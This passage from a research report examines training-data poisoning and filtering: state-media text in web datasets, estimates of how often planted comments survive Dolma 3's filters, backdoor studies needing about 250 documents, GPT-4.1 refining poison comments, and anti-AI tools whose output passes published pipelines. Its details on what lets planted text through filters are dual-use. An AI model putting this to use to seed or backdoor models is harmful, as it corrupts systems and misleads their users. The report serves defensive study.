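A more recent audit concerns text that governments write to influence readers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government and about 199,000 more from an official study app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long sequences of words that also appeared in these articles.

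They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a curator who blocked those sites would have missed the other 88%.

Waight and colleagues also tested whether this kind of text can change a model. They further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 scripted articles. When asked questions in Chinese, the resulting model answered more favourably to the Chinese government than the original did almost 80% of the time. The articles were concentrated at the end of training, so they may have much less effect when scattered through trillions of tokens.

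The team also studied commercial models, whose training data they could not see. They took distinctive 20-word phrases from the scripted articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced the rest. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The researchers conclude that the models had probably seen the scripted text in training. They could not count the scripted documents, as they could in an open dataset, or tell whether the developers' filters had removed any.

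An auditor inside a commercial laboratory could do the count there, but would need the collection of scripted articles from earlier research on Chinese newspapers and a reason to look for them. Someone hired for a general safety review would probably have neither.

Audits can be much simpler when the dataset keeps each page's web address. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the addresses in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, against a database of state media. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those pages came from outlets under government control.

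In English, government-controlled outlets, as opposed to independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% of state-media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in controlled outlets' share of state-media pages since 2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers, which no change to FineWeb's filters could reverse. Their method also misses state text copied onto other sites, which made up most of the state text in the Chinese data.

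### Who looked, and who repaired

Supporters of open software often argue that many eyes will find a fault sooner than a few. LAION similarly argues that anybody can inspect an open dataset and help improve it. But as Schneier points out, somebody has to look for the faults and somebody has to fix them.

Outsiders did examine both datasets, though not quickly. The audit of C4 appeared in April 2021, about 18 months after the dataset. LAION-5B had been public for well over a year before Stanford's report, and there were earlier warnings. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse images in their data as early as 2021, according to 404 Media. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April of that year. The person who tipped off Thiel had already tried and failed to get anyone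 to act.

An audit could also change what one company did without improving the data for anyone else. Fortune (2023) reports that Google held back its image generator Imagen in 2022 after an audit of a LAION dataset found pornography and racist slurs, but LAION's collections stayed online for another year. Many people had seen signs of trouble by then, but until Thiel, none of them had all the tools, time and legal protection needed to produce a count rather than anecdotes.

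LAION acted almost immediately once Stanford had a count. It had heard of the report from a journalist only a day before publication, and it complains that Stanford should have told it first, as security researchers normally do. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said that European privacy law required immediate deletion. However, at the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of no model built on the data that anyone had withdrawn because of the finding.

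C4's blocklist broke no law, and the findings about it led to much less action than those about LAION. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using such lists and had already supplied a version of C4 without one. Yet some later datasets include C4 itself. When Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, 13 were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

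Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found few attempts to reduce this kind of harm. They single out the original Dolma, whose makers checked how their toxicity classifier treated different English dialects. Stranisci and Hardmeier also filtered pages from August 2024 with the word list that C4 used. The list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men.

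The same survey found that most developers now release neither their filtering scripts nor the results. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the report on Google's Gemma models, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but gives almost no further detail about the filtering. Thiel noticed a similar change in image generation, where some newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with better safeguards but less information about the training data. Developers may have drawn an unhelpful lesson from LAION's experience, since publishing data risks a scandal that closed competitors can avoid.

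## Planted comments tested against Dolma 3's published filters

Open data helped outsiders find the faults in C4 and LAION-5B, but seeders can use published filters too. Graf and colleagues used Dolma 3's filters to estimate how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They then let a language model revise the comments using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. Access to the filters therefore seems to give little help to seeders who plant comments. This is probably because a comment is only a small part of a page, so the result may not hold for seeders who write whole pages.

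### The chance that a comment gets through

The method, called HalfLife, estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that one attempt to plant text ends with that text in the final dataset. It multiplies three chances:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The team measured each chance only on the pages left after the previous step. They began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found signs of commenting software on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they edited the stored copies, replacing existing comments with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction program Ai2 used for Dolma 3 and Dolma 3's heuristic rules, English filters and quality classifier.

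| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Heuristic rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, but only about 0.13% of all the pages a seeder tries would end up in the dataset. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, a difference too large to be rounding. To get 250 planted documents into the dataset, a seeder would on average have to try about 187,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.00134), or 167,000 at the introduction's rate. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting.

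Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. A comment that does appear on a page has about a 3.9% chance of inclusion (0.719 × 0.055), so roughly 6,300 such comments would yield 250 documents.

However, the true chance could be lower for several reasons. In a separate count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account, and the team acknowledges that some sites have defences that a stored page doesn't show. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. A real comment would have to stay up until the crawler next visited, and the crawler might not return.

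The effect of deduplication is harder to judge. It made no difference in the study, but a sample of this size would contain few copies of any page. In the full Dolma 3 pipeline, deduplication removed three-quarters of the documents that reached that stage. That might not hinder someone planting comments much, since Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled copy of a page, the one most likely to include a new comment. HalfLife also counts each surviving page once, although Dolma 3 repeats its best pages up to seven times.

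The threat is smaller than Graf and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia suggests. They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. To reach 0.13%, a seeder would have to comment on every page that takes comments, almost 70 million pages in a crawl of two billion. The comparison also counts a page with one planted comment as a whole planted document, though other people may have written nearly all of its text.

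The method can also rule out a route, as it did with advertising. The team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements, because advertising networks add their content only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the team ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, most advertisements loaded in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the remaining text came from advertisers. This barrier keeps advertisers' text out even though how it works is public.

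### Where the figure of 250 comes from

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They studied backdoors, which are behaviours a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the trigger was a short phrase, and the planted documents taught the model to produce gibberish after it.

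Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through the text at random. They trained 72 models in total, because they also varied the amount of clean text and ran each setting three times.

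The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents' share of tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the effect was no weaker. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

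Corrupting a model may take more than 250 comments, because comments are much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues planted. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment. Matching that amount of text would take 8,400 comments and, at HalfLife's estimate, attempts on more than six million pages. Souly and colleagues varied the number of planted documents but not their length, so their results don't show whether the number of comments needed is closer to 250 or 8,400.

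The number of planted examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors in models that use software tools, also found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. But its experiments planted the examples during fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, and the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750.

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data and did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, argued that the finding was of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty was getting any text into a dataset, regardless of how many examples they needed. HalfLife attempts to measure that difficulty.

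### Revising the comments with feedback

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) thought it plausible that a dedicated attacker could get round a fixed list of filters, and they asked for tests of different filtering strategies. Graf and colleagues tested one such attack using comments. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, a message to plant and asked for a comment likely to pass the quality filters. They put the comment on a simulated page, ran the page through the pipeline and told the model whether the comment had survived. The model used this feedback to write new versions over several rounds.

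The messages included false claims about subjects such as science and medicine, damaging falsehoods about public figures, and statements meant to confuse a future model about who made it. GPT-4.1 could reword the comments freely as long as it kept the message, but later wordings did not pass the filters significantly more often than the first ones.

The first version was written to pass quality filters, but without any filter results to work from. Comparing it with later versions therefore gives a rough measure of how much running the filters helps a seeder who already knows they exist. For comments, the gain was too small to detect.

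The main explanation is probably that the filters score whole pages. The blight article in the earlier example has about 250 words, so a comment of average length would make up only about an eighth of the page. The English filters require a probability above 0.65 that the page is in English and at least two very common English words, and the article meets both requirements whatever the comment says. Whether the page passes the limits on length, repetition and symbols also depends mostly on the article. One rule blocks pages by web address, so the comment's wording doesn't affect it.

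Quality scores work similarly. Dolma 3's fastText classifier averages over the words on a page, so a short comment changes the score only a little. In one example from the study, the planted comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored only about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that was nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic. A fluent comment on a page so far above the threshold is likely to pass the filter on the first attempt, and revising a comment will rarely get a page through if it scores far below.

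The survival rate of ordinary comments also suggests that revising the planted ones would gain little. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. If the difference is real and a seeder could eliminate it by revising the text, the inclusion probability would rise from 0.134% to 0.176%. The attempts needed for 250 documents would fall from about 187,000 to 142,000. That is about a quarter fewer, which is useful but hardly decisive for someone with automated tools. Carefully written text could in principle pass more often than natural comments, but GPT-4.1 did not achieve this.

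This is one experiment with one language model, and a more capable model or a longer search might find improvements that GPT-4.1 missed. More seriously, it tested only the wording of comments. A seeder can also choose where to comment, and published filters and datasets contain information about which pages get in. If a seeder knew in advance exactly which pages would pass, the chance of surviving the filters would rise from 5.5% to 100%, an 18-fold gain. Nobody could achieve the full gain, because pages change and developers revise their filters between versions. But the possible gain from choosing pages, which the experiment did not measure, is far larger than the gain from rewording comments.

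The experiment also did not cover seeders who control the whole page, such as the firm with a single product page. That firm writes nearly all the text the filters score, so access to the filters could help it much more than it helps someone who adds two sentences under a stranger's article.

### Effects on the trained models

Planted text that reaches the dataset helps a seeder only if it changes how a model behaves. Graf and colleagues tested this separately, using a test adapted from Zhang, Rando and colleagues. They trained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text with planted statements that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each pair of rivals, they wrote 60 questions with biased answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted side than to the same answer with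 the names swapped.

The table gives the percentage-point increase in that preference over a clean model of the same size when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Instruction tuning is further training on example conversations, which here contained no planted text.

| Model size (parameters) | Chat transcript, before tuning | Chat transcript, after tuning | Plain text, before tuning | Plain text, after tuning |
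|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before tuning, the planted text had a clear effect at every model size. After tuning, the chat transcripts kept about 40% of their effect on the smallest model and about 14% on the largest. Plain text without speaker labels looks most like a real comment and would be hardest to filter out, but it had no lasting effect on the largest model. A third format, which marked the question and answer only with "Q" and "A", left an increase of 2.2 points. With just 20 test questions per pair of rivals, differences of two or three points are weak evidence of any effect.

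These doses are also much larger than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 52 million tokens, or about a million comments of average length. Even the lowest dose in the study, 0.001%, equals about 10,000 comments for that model. By HalfLife's estimate, a seeder would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many into the dataset. That dose raised the preference for the planted side by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after. The study therefore shows that comments can reach a dataset and that large amounts of similar text can bias a model, but not that 250 comments would have any effect.

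The decline with size may not be general. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) found that a planted behaviour survived clean later training and grew stronger as models increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They planted a hidden response to a trigger, whereas Graf and colleagues tried to shift a general preference, and the two may respond differently to tuning. Commercial models are far larger than any in these studies and go through more extensive later training, so neither trend can safely be extended to them.

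Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step on planted pages that had passed every filter, using GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetitions, planted to teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%. In documents meant to make a model give harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of them, but the trigger phrase survived in 6.7%.

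Rewriting is meant to preserve a passage's meaning but not its exact wording, so it would probably destroy most gibberish backdoors like the one Souly and colleagues planted, even if the seeder knew about the step in advance. It protects much less against fluent propaganda or marketing, because the message is in the meaning.

### Openness as a risk and as a condition of the study

Graf and colleagues warn that open-data developers may be easier to target, because an attacker could use the developers' published sources and tools to refine planted text or decide where to put it. They did not measure how large this advantage is, and the revision experiment they cite as an example found no significant gain. They also worry about developers of models in languages with less text online, where the same number of planted comments would make up a larger share of the data.

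The study depended on the same openness, because the team needed Dolma 3's rules, its classifier and the quality threshold for each topic to calculate the 5.5% survival rate. One of the five authors, Noah Smith, also works at Ai2, and he and two of the others helped write the 2024 paper that introduced Ai2's OLMo models. They may have known the pipeline better than most outsiders, and they have some professional interest in open data. But the study's warning about open developers applies to Ai2 itself, and the team released its code so that others can check the estimate.

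The study has no equivalent figure for a closed pipeline. Graf and colleagues caution that other filters may give different results and that commercial laboratories may crawl the web differently from Common Crawl. Outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory with secret filters removes all comments, which could put the inclusion probability near zero, or uses looser filters, which could raise it above 0.13%.

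The team suggests that developers fix this weakness by removing comments during extraction or filtering them separately from the main text. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and flag repetitive comments. If an extraction program removed every comment it detected, better wording wouldn't help someone planting comments, so publishing that step would give away little. But the program would also remove useful comments, such as a reader's correction to bad advice about tomato blight.

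## Output of anti-AI tools tested against four published pipelines

After counting anti-AI actions on Reddit, Zhang and colleagues tested whole pages. A website's owner controls all of a page's words and its layout, while a commenter controls only a few words. They ran the output of three tools that people use against AI crawlers through four published curation pipelines: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM for text, and StarCoder2 for source code. The pipelines rejected most of the text, but deliberately faulty code passed almost as often as ordinary code. There is no sign that the tools' developers tuned this output to the published filters, so the output that passed is evidence that the filters are weak, not that publishing them did harm.

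### Three tools with different aims

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates new text and code each time a crawler requests a page. Most of the text resembles technical documentation. Participating website owners set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to the service. Its stated purpose, quoted in atomic128's Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain*, is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

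According to Red Hot Cyber, Poison Fountain's creators drew on the backdoor study by Souly and colleagues, in which every planted document contained the same trigger. But when Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the tool, each error they confirmed appeared only once. The backdoor result doesn't show that thousands of unrelated errors would have a similar effect.

Nepenthes and Iocaine, the two crawler tarpits, have the more modest aim of mainly wasting crawlers' resources. Aaron B, the pseudonymous developer of Nepenthes, said in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* that trapped crawlers keep using up resources while "doing nothing helpful". Harming models is secondary. The Nepenthes website, quoted by OSNews, describes the generated text as optional and "hopefully accelerating model collapse", meaning the decline of models trained on machine-made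 text.

Both tarpits generate text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to how often it follows the previous one in some source text. Neighbouring words usually fit together, but the sentences rarely make sense. Iocaine's developer, Gergely Nagy, gave Open Source Security (2026) two reasons for serving such pages instead of error messages. Some crawlers had responded to errors by disguising themselves more, and the pages let him hand out specially marked links. These links appear nowhere else, so a later request for one identifies a crawler even if it is disguised as an ordinary browser.

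A tarpit can succeed even if developers later filter out all its text. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into an Iocaine site on their own machine and stopped it after 1,500 requests, when it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. A comparable site built from real text ran out of pages after 395 requests.

### What Common Crawl stored

Zhang and colleagues used Reddit posts to find eight public addresses that were said to serve output from anti-AI tools. They checked what Common Crawl had stored from each address between January and June 2026. The archive held tool output from three of them, in 704 captures containing 564 distinct documents. Of these documents, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built himself, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The team also found 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but did not count them because no Reddit post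 had disclosed those sites.

All these pages came from sites owned by the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain installation among the eight did not appear in Common Crawl. Other website owners may be serving Poison Fountain's output without saying so, and a search for known errors wouldn't find them because the service doesn't repeat its errors. Still, 14 confirmed documents in six months is a tiny number compared with the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly crawl.

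Controlling a whole page may be a disadvantage at this stage, because the owner of an obscure new site has to wait for Common Crawl to find it, while a commenter can choose a page that the crawler already visits.

### How much of the text survived

To measure survival rates, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the four pipelines, using filters from Hugging Face's DataTrove library where available. They tested 968 text responses from Poison Fountain, 2,000 pages from Iocaine and 4,000 from Nepenthes. Half of the Nepenthes pages came from a Markov chain trained on old books and half from one trained on web text. For comparison, they also tested unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, pages already in FineWeb, and genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects.

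| Text tested | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

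Poison Fountain's text did much worse than ordinary English web pages under FineWeb and about as well under C4. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text appears to do better under both pipelines when compared with ordinary pages in all languages, but that comparison is misleading because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English and these pipelines discard the rest.

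One FineWeb rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the pipeline's Poison Fountain removals. Technical documentation often fails this rule because it is full of numbers and symbols, and the genuine documentation survived even less often than the fake. Poison Fountain's low survival rate in FineWeb therefore has little to do with the errors in its text.

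DCLM kept few pages from any source, accepting 2.0% of the nonsense pages from Nepenthes and only 1.2% of the pages from FineWeb. Its quality classifier was less helpful than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier alone, it passed 11.2% of real English pages but 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 89.7% of Iocaine's. The low final rates for these two tools must therefore come almost entirely from earlier steps. For Iocaine, the language filter removed 93.9% of the pages and handwritten rules removed the rest.

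FineWeb-Edu's classifier did no better at telling Poison Fountain's text from real web pages. It gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave FineWeb pages. Both averages are far below the score needed to enter FineWeb-Edu, so the higher average doesn't mean the dataset would include much of Poison Fountain's text.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in the released FineWeb dataset. Of the three captured sources, only Nepenthes had pages in the archive early enough to be included. They searched two crawls from 2025 that held 36 captured Nepenthes pages and found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. The page includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for English.

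One page in 36 is close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that the rebuilt pipeline kept. This is some evidence that the rebuilt version behaves like the original, though a single page can't confirm it. One page in a dataset of this size is also very unlikely to affect a model. Larger amounts might, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the tools' output.

### Faulty code passes as ordinary code

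Poison Fountain's code passed filtering much more often than its text. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub and 95.3% of files from The Stack, an already filtered collection. StarCoder2's filters remove near-copies, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. Nearly all of Poison Fountain's code is grammatically valid and has none of these problems.

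However, three members of the team checked 164 code samples by hand and found that 66.5% were defective, meaning they called functions that don't exist, misused real ones, stated something false or contained broken logic. One program wrote an empty value when data was present and tried to write the data when there was none. After the StarCoder2 filters had run, 65.2% of the remaining samples were defective, so the filters had removed sound and faulty code at almost the same rate.

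Zhang and colleagues report no similar hand check of ordinary GitHub files, which also contain mistakes, so the extra harm from Poison Fountain's code is unclear. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web crawls, so the 93.6% applies only to code that somebody uploads, although at least one other tool already automates the uploading.

### One page format under three pipelines

The blogger's tarpit did far better than Nepenthes or Iocaine. It also serves Markov nonsense, but 69.1% of its archived pages survived FineWeb and 63.6% survived C4. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its page format and filled it with text from their own Markov chain. They changed one feature at a time and ran each version through the three text pipelines.

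| Version of the page | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Very common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Sixty links instead of five | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

Removing the end punctuation cut the survival rate under FineWeb by 75.5 percentage points, as expected from a pipeline that discards pages with too few punctuated lines. The text was nonsense with or without the punctuation. The survival rate also fell under C4, which has its own punctuation rule.

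Other changes affected only one of these two pipelines. Adding symbols eliminated every page under FineWeb but made no difference under C4, which doesn't use the rules that FineWeb borrowed from MassiveText. Adding links affected only C4, which works from the full page, whereas FineWeb's extraction program treats a list of links as a menu and drops it.

The pipelines' results differed most for pages with shorter paragraphs. FineWeb rejected almost all pages in this format, while DCLM kept some of them and none in any other format. A seeder who tested only against FineWeb would abandon this format, and could end up using one that FineWeb nearly always accepts and DCLM always rejects.

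The figures for C4 and DCLM depend partly on the source text, Charles Darwin's nineteenth-century scientific prose. C4's word blocklist rejected about half the pages because they discussed sexual selection. DCLM's classifier rejected every page in the original format, so its 0.0% survival rate with and without punctuation doesn't show that punctuation is irrelevant to DCLM. The FineWeb result is more robust. Survival under FineWeb rose to 96.7% when the team switched to modern web text.

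Knowing one public filter is less useful when pipelines select different pages, because a seeder usually can't tell which pipeline the next developer will use. This is only a partial defence, because anyone can run all the published pipelines, and the same page can do well under both FineWeb and C4, as the original format did. Satisfying DCLM too is probably much harder, since it rejected nearly 99% of the pages already in FineWeb.

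### Why checking form can't reveal a falsehood

A user in the Hacker News thread posted a sample of Poison Fountain's code that gives the Earth's mean radius as 7,381 km instead of about 6,371 km. Correcting the figure would change two digits but not the line lengths, punctuation or share of symbols. A filter that measures only those features must therefore give both versions the same result, whatever its thresholds are and whether or not anyone outside the company knows them.

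A quality classifier might score the two versions slightly differently, because its scores depend on the exact words. But its makers trained it to recognise a style of writing, so there is no reason to expect the true version to score higher.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with three sets of poisoned documents from earlier research (film reviews, computer code and chatbot answers) and their clean originals. Across all the filters and pipelines, survival rates for poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In some cases the poisoned documents had the higher survival rate, because the planted text had lengthened a very short document or replaced a chatbot's brief refusal with a fluent answer.

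Statistical tests of word use can catch some nonsense. A common one measures perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. With the HTML tags removed, only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed a perplexity filter. However, Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for pages in FineWeb, so the same filter would rate it above genuine web text. Another user in the Hacker News thread had expected statistical tests to catch Poison Fountain's output easily.

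None of the published pipelines in the study uses a perplexity filter. Adding one would probably remove most tarpit text. Publishing the filter would do little to help current tarpits evade it, because their developers would have to generate more natural text, which takes more computing resources. According to LinuxLinks, Nagy tuned Iocaine's generator to use about as many resources as serving a static file.

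To catch fluent errors, a developer has to check the content itself. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the human checkers' instructions for finding defects in Poison Fountain's output. The best models agreed with the humans on 80% of the documents. The models did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which often require reading the whole document. Running a large model over every page would also be very expensive.

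Developers who know where a page came from can filter it without judging its content. Poison Fountain has to advertise its address to recruit website owners, so developers can also find the address and block it. Blocking it won't catch pages that other sites pass on from the service, because those appear under the sites' own addresses.

### Did publishing the filters help these tools?

Nepenthes and Iocaine were almost certainly not designed to get past the published filters. Their developers describe wasting crawlers' resources and exposing disguised crawlers. The tools' output also fails tests that anyone could have run, since the C4 rules were public long before either tool came out and FineWeb had been available for months. FineWeb's extraction program found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 Iocaine pages.

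It is less certain whether Poison Fountain was tuned to pass published filters. Its developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the developer tested any of them against those filters. But the output they collected that August still failed FineWeb mostly because of a single public rule, which anyone who had run the filter on a few hundred samples would have noticed. The code in the output needed no tuning, since ordinary source files pass just as easily.

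The Reddit discussions also suggest that few of these people run the filters. Zhang and colleagues read 43 threads that made testable claims about the output of such tools. In 11 threads, people asserted that the output would get past training-data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. The participants could have resolved much of this disagreement by running free software.

If nobody tuned the tools' output to pass these filters, keeping the filters secret would not have changed the share that got through. Commercial laboratories may use different filters, but Zhang and colleagues tested no proprietary pipeline, so there are no survival rates to compare. Secrecy might not keep a laboratory's filters from the people spreading this text. Futurism repeats an unnamed source's claim that members of the Poison Fountain project work for major US AI companies.

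The page-format experiment suggests that a more careful seeder could gain from access to the filters. Revising comments with feedback from Dolma 3's filters made no detectable difference, whereas a page's survival under FineWeb ranged from almost zero to more than 90% depending on its overall format. But Zhang and colleagues started with a format that already passed and made it worse, so this range does not measure how much a seeder would gain from published filters. Their abstract nevertheless describes the punctuation result as a gain from adding full stops. The blogger's pages, like most people's writing, already had full stops.

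The benefit therefore depends on what the seeder would have written without seeing the filter. An ordinary article would usually pass anyway. A firm's product page of prices, specifications and short phrases is much more likely to fail, and its owner could use a published filter to find out why. Measuring the benefit would require having people write whole pages with and without access to the filters, which Zhang and colleagues did not attempt.

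## Commercial laboratories: how much a secret filter hides

Researchers could test planted comments and tarpit pages against Dolma 3 and FineWeb because anyone can run those filters. Outsiders can't run the filters that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use, but seeders may still learn something about these closed pipelines from the companies' papers, the software they release, or public classifiers that resemble the hidden ones. How much secrecy protects a pipeline depends on how much seeders can learn this way.

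### What the companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company has made a particular fact public. Three indicators cover data processing: the methods a company uses to turn collected data into training data, the purpose of each method, and how the company carries it out.

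IBM received all 34 points for the resources that go into a model, including these three. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each received at most three, while Mistral and Midjourney received none. Anthropic earned three points for describing how it acquires data, so it can't have earned any for describing how it processes that data. At least 11 of the 13 companies got no credit for giving a third party direct access to their training data.

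The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, and a company may reveal more about its other work. Nvidia declined to take part, but its researchers had already released a large web dataset and its quality classifiers with *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024). But developers that let people download a model often keep its filters secret. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

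### Anthropic's experiment with a safety filter

Anthropic has published more about one experimental filter than you would expect from its score. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data.

The team compared six kinds of classifier. The cheapest searched for names from a list of dangerous items, and one of the most expensive asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against written rules. The team had no labelled documents for testing, so it asked Claude to write harmful and harmless ones. The Sonnet classifier had the best F1 score on these documents, 0.96, but running it over all the training data would have cost too much. The team instead chose a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

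They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss.

| Topic | Published | Withheld |
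|---|---|---|
| The classifier | The six types tested and the one chosen | Its weights and the list of dangerous names |
| Its training | The general method, with a reference to sample rules | The labelled documents |
| The cutoff | A score of 0.939 | Any means of calculating a document's score |
| What it removes | A statement that staff checked samples and found them correctly flagged | The share of documents removed |
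| Its effects | Changes in test scores | The exact sizes of the models |
| Its use | The experiment | Whether any released version of Claude was trained with the filter |

Anthropic could publish its cutoff of 0.939 without helping anyone get past the filter, because the number is useless to someone who can't calculate the score. By contrast, anyone can check a page against FineWeb's 12% punctuation cutoff by counting lines.

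The filter targets weapons information and presumably wouldn't remove a false claim about tomato blight. Chen and colleagues don't describe how Anthropic selects ordinary web pages for quality, which is the step most seeders need to pass.

### Reasons for secrecy

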